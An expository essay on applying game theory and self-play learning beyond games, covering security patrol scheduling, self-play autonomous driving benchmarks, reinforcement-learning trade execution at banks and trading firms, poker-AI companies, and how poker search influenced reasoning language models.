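Suppose one patrol protects two terminals. A successful attack does 3 units of damage at the first terminal and 1 at the second, and the patrol stops any attack where it is present. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, an attacker who has watched it will hit the second and do 1 unit of damage. If the patrol splits its time equally, the attacker will do more damage by choosing the first terminal, averaging 1.5 units. If the patrol guards the first terminal with probability $p$, the expected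 damage is $3(1-p)$ from an attack there and $p$ from an attack on the second. These are equal when $p$ is 3/4, and the average damage is then 0.75 at either terminal.

Knowing these odds doesn't help the attacker as long as each day's choice stays random. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds.

Commitment also removes two difficulties that general-sum games usually have. A Nash equilibrium may be hard to find, but Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a defender facing one known type of attacker can find the best commitment quickly with linear programming, even if the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. The two sides also can't follow different equilibria, because the defender fixes the odds first and the attacker makes the best reply to them. ARMOR allows for several types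 of attacker, which makes the computation harder but still manageable for an airport.

Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody can measure whether game-theoretic security schedules prevent them. Fare dodging is common enough to measure. In a trial on Los Angeles Metro trains, officers who followed game-theoretic schedules caught more fare dodgers than officers who followed schedules based on human judgement.

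Tambe's group later built PAWS, a program that helps rangers plan patrols against poachers. In field tests at Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, it forecast where poachers would strike well enough to guide patrols. These tests support the forecasts more than the random schedules, and finding more snares does not show that poaching has fallen.

PAWS also learns how poachers behave from patrol records instead of assuming that they make the best possible reply to the patrols, so its task is closer to prediction than to playing against a strategic opponent.

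### Driving with 150 copies

Outside games, self-play among many agents has had its most striking success in simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple that trains cars by self-play.

Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, and 38,400 worlds run at once. One small neural network, with six million parameters, controls every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user gets a destination and random weights on rewards such as those for avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. As a result, some are cautious, some are likely to run a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. They can see each other's position and speed, but not destination or weights.

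A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics chips. The researchers put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run.

The researchers then tested the system, without further training, on three benchmarks from other groups: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best earlier system on each, although some of those systems had been trained specifically for that benchmark. In 44,097 Waymax scenes it had 187 collisions, of which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five to be avoidable and the system's fault. The rest happened because the benchmark's cars hit it in ways it could not prevent, such as by swerving into it, or because the scene began with a collision already in progress, typically with a pedestrian.

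GIGAFLOW's cars average more than 3 million simulated kilometres per incident, while human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. But the cars were driving among copies of themselves, all set to put safety first, and have never driven on a real road.

Other groups have since adopted the approach. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company trains self-driving lorries by self-play, and calls driving "a multiplayer game". Because this is the company's account of its own product, it is better evidence that the method is being used than that it works well.

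### Why driving carried over when Diplomacy did not

DORA also trained among copies of itself, but it then did badly among players with other habits. One likely reason GIGAFLOW did better is that its designers supplied many of the driving habits through its maps, which show lanes and their directions, and its rewards, which cover lane-keeping, red lights and stop signs.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this reward as minimalistic, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine separately tuned terms and call the approach labour-intensive and brittle. The two papers share an author, Eugene Vinitsky, so the criticism is partly a researcher's reassessment of earlier work. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that without such terms, an agent told only to reach its destination safely might drive there in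 reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

Timing probably matters too. Diplomacy orders are secret, so a player who misjudges an ally finds out too late to respond. A driver can respond within a fraction of a second of seeing another car slow down, so two drivers approaching a junction can settle who goes first without a rule agreed beforehand.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tests whether cars trained by self-play follow priority rules. Its researchers, who hope to deploy such a car in the Estonian city of Tartu, set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. A human driver on the side road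 would expect to wait, and one behind the car on the main road would not expect it to stop.

Cars from the same project sometimes got stuck when they met unfamiliar cars in the CARLA driving simulator. A car would pull out to pass the vehicle in front and meet another coming the other way, and both would brake and stay stopped.

The project scored 17 to 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. It departed from the original setup by using networks about a tenth of the size and training them on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. CARLA also penalised the cars for passing stop signs, which their training had never rewarded them for obeying.

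A driver may need little knowledge of convention to do well on the benchmarks. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that a car following its lane and checking for collisions gets nearly perfect scores on a widely used nuPlan test. They therefore picked 1,000 busier scenes from recordings of real traffic and varied who drove the other cars. The table shows scores out of 100 for several drivers, including a self-play driver they trained.

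| Driver under test | Among self-play cars | Among simple rule-based cars | Among cautious cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59 | 45 | 40 | 37 |
| Rules only | 29 | 24 | 8 | 21 |
| Imitation of human driving | 34 | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| Rules, with self-play as a backup | 74 | 57 | 39 | 52 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers overfit to the opponents they trained with. The table supports this only in part. The rules-only driver had no training opponents, yet it too did better among self-play cars than in the other three kinds of traffic, so those cars may be easier to drive among. But the imitation driver did best among the replayed humans, where the self-play driver did worst, as one would expect if each had adapted to the kind of driving it learned from. Even so, the self-play driver clearly beat the imitation driver in every other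 kind of traffic.

A little human data helps cars trained by self-play avoid causing collisions with human traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded cars only for arriving safely and penalized them for straying from an imitation of human driving. A similar penalty improved Diplomacy programs. Using 30 minutes of recorded driving reduced the share of drives in which the car caused a collision with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on 52 days of recordings caused a collision in 1.6% of drives.

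The improvement didn't extend to every kind of accident. Cars with the 30 minutes of data left the road more often (in 1.4% of drives, compared with 0.6%), so the share that arrived without either kind of accident barely changed (96.8%, compared with 96.7%). The replayed drivers also can't react, so these tests haven't shown how people would respond to the cars.

### Programs that carry out banks' orders

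Banks were among the first to use reinforcement learning in live trading, for the narrow job of carrying out a client's order. A client who wants to buy a million shares usually wants the bank to split the order up, so as not to push the price higher. A common yardstick is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades over a period, with larger trades counting for more:

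$$\mathrm{VWAP}=\frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the price of trade $i$ and $q_i$ is its size. If 1,000 shares trade at £10 and 3,000 at £10.20, the VWAP is £10.15. A program that bought at an average of £10.12 has saved its client 3p a share.

JPMorgan's program for this job, LOXM, learned from billions of past and simulated trades. According to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), the bank planned to use it worldwide after a successful test in Europe. FIA, a futures industry trade association, reported on a conference where Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's electronic trading research in Europe, explained the training. The bank sent simulated orders to a simulated exchange, worked out how they would execute and how far they would move the price, and rewarded the program accordingly.

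Other traders therefore appear in LOXM's training only as an effect on the price. They have no goals and can't learn to anticipate its orders. This is a reasonable simplification for a program designed to trade unnoticed, as long as nobody learns to recognise its orders.

JPMorgan has said little publicly about LOXM in recent years, so its present status is unclear. The bank phased out a separate model for trading currencies, launched in 2019, because of its complexity and problems with interpreting the data, and moved to simpler models that it could explain to clients more easily, *Risk.net* reported in *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*.

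Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) has kept Aiden, the trading program it launched in 2020. Verdict describes Aiden as a flagship product whose first task was to match or beat the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). RBC later planned to extend the method from shares to currencies and interest rates. American Banker's *At RBC, Bobby Grubert is moving AI from a tool* quotes the bank's head of AI, who started in the role in May 2025, as calling Aiden a foundation for the bank's later work.

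*About Aiden*, from the bank RBC's research arm, RBC Borealis, traces the promise of reinforcement learning to 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory. But it describes Aiden as adapting to "constantly shifting market conditions", which suggests an environment rather than a set of rivals.

*Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (Ardon, Vadori and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator in which two groups of traders learn at the same time: those who offer to buy and sell, and those who take up those offers. Each group has to adapt to the other, so the other traders are players in the simulation. But the simulator is a tool for studying markets, and it doesn't include everyone a real trading program would meet.

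### What became of the poker companies

When Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, Fortune (2019) argued that most real-world decisions are much more like poker than Go, because poker involves deception and luck. Several poker researchers had already started companies based on that idea.

Sandholm, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Noam Brown, founded two companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Strategic Machine received an exclusive licence to the technology behind Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm described as largely independent of poker. Strategy Robot focused on military planning and war simulations, and Card Player reports that it won a two-year, $10 million contract with the US Army. There is little public evidence of how well either company's methods perform outside poker. This is unsurprising for military work, but it leaves the claim that the technology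 is largely independent of poker untested.

The best-documented attempt to apply poker methods to trading is by EquiLibre Technologies, a company in Prague. Its three founders had all worked at DeepMind, but none had worked in finance. Two of them helped create DeepStack, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker at about the same time as Libratus did.

EquiLibre took more than a year to build a prototype. In late 2023 it agreed to work exclusively with Tower Research Capital, a high-speed trading firm in New York, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024). In July 2026 Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026) reported that investors had valued EquiLibre at more than $500 million. The company said its agents were trading billions of dollars a day in the S&P 500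 and Nasdaq markets. If so, learning agents already trade on a scale that is barely visible in regulators' surveys of autonomous AI.

The Recursive adds that EquiLibre claims never to have had a losing month, but has published neither results nor methods to support this. Such a record would be less remarkable than it sounds, because firms that make huge numbers of small, quick trades can profit very steadily. Virtu, another high-speed trader, told investors in 2014 that it had lost money on only one day in five years. An outsider can't tell how much of EquiLibre's success comes from learning and how much from Tower's speed and access to markets. Trading billions of dollars a day also doesn't show how much profit the company makes.

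EquiLibre trained a network for trading rather than reusing a finished poker player, and it apparently didn't reuse the exact poker algorithm either. Martin Schmid, its chief executive, told Charles University in Prague that the network learned through algorithms similar to those for poker, but that games have far less noise than markets. He had earlier told Bloomberg that nobody could take learning methods from games and "naively apply them" to financial data. The agents learn from past and live market data, which suggests that they treat other traders at least partly as background, though the company hasn't said enough to be sure.

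### From poker search to reasoning models

The most influential result of poker research may be an idea about when a program should do its computation. Noam Brown has recounted the idea's history in several talks.

In 2015 Claudico, an earlier program from Sandholm's group, lost to four poker professionals over 80,000 hands. It had done nearly all its computation beforehand and usually acted almost at once, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands. Brown and Sandholm then had Libratus use search to work out a better strategy during play, and it won in 2017. Brown told the TED AI conference in October 2024 that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

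Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 to make such methods general, and worked on o1, a language model released in September 2024. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did better on mathematics problems as OpenAI let it think for longer. Leading language models now routinely reason before answering.

Reasoning models use very little of the poker algorithm. Pluribus searches through possible actions and balances its play across every hand it could hold, so that opponents can't easily tell which one it has. A reasoning model that solves an equation has no opponent and writes ordinary text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo-style tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, but couldn't make it work at scale because text has far more possible continuations than a board game.

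Brown's account is also one participant's view, and the idea has several origins. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps, and that work didn't come from games. The experience with poker seems to have mattered most because it gave reason to expect large gains from extra thinking time when most laboratories were spending their money on larger models.

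### What the successes have in common

Most of these successful systems had a good enough simulator to practise in, but even a perfect simulator does not guarantee success. A computer can reproduce the rules of Diplomacy exactly, yet DORA still failed against players it had not trained with.

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect either. The cars trained for Tartu made no meaningful progress in CARLA, which models vehicles differently, until their training randomly varied how strongly each car responded to its controls. Training on many slightly wrong versions of a car can prepare a program for the real one. Doing the same for trading would mean guessing the range of strategies other traders might switch to, which is much harder than guessing how a car steers.

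A clear score also helps, as long as it measures the right thing. The Tartu cars lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but that line covered only their own lane. In about 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. AlphaTensor doesn't have this loophole because a set of multiplications is either correct or incorrect. Driving has no agreed score. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it. GIGAFLOW did well on both, so a program can sometimes succeed without an agreed score.

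Driving also shows that methods from games can transfer where people's conventions matter. But researchers had to supply those conventions, through the rewards in GIGAFLOW and through recordings in Cornelisse and colleagues' work. The Diplomacy programs that succeeded learned them from human games. Transfer is hardest where conventions matter and nobody has a record of them, as in a private negotiation between two companies.

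Superhuman Go programs meet all of these conditions. They have a perfect simulator and a clear score, and they depend on no conventions. They still lose to opponents trained to find their mistakes, so it also matters whether anyone is looking for those mistakes. Nobody gains by making a sorting routine fail, while some people would gain by getting past airport patrols, but the probabilities in the patrol schedule are chosen on the assumption that an attacker knows them.

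A trading program has rivals who profit from its errors, and it has no accurate simulator of how they will respond. EquiLibre's record would be the strongest exception to these conditions so far if outsiders could confirm it and show that the learning agents produced it.
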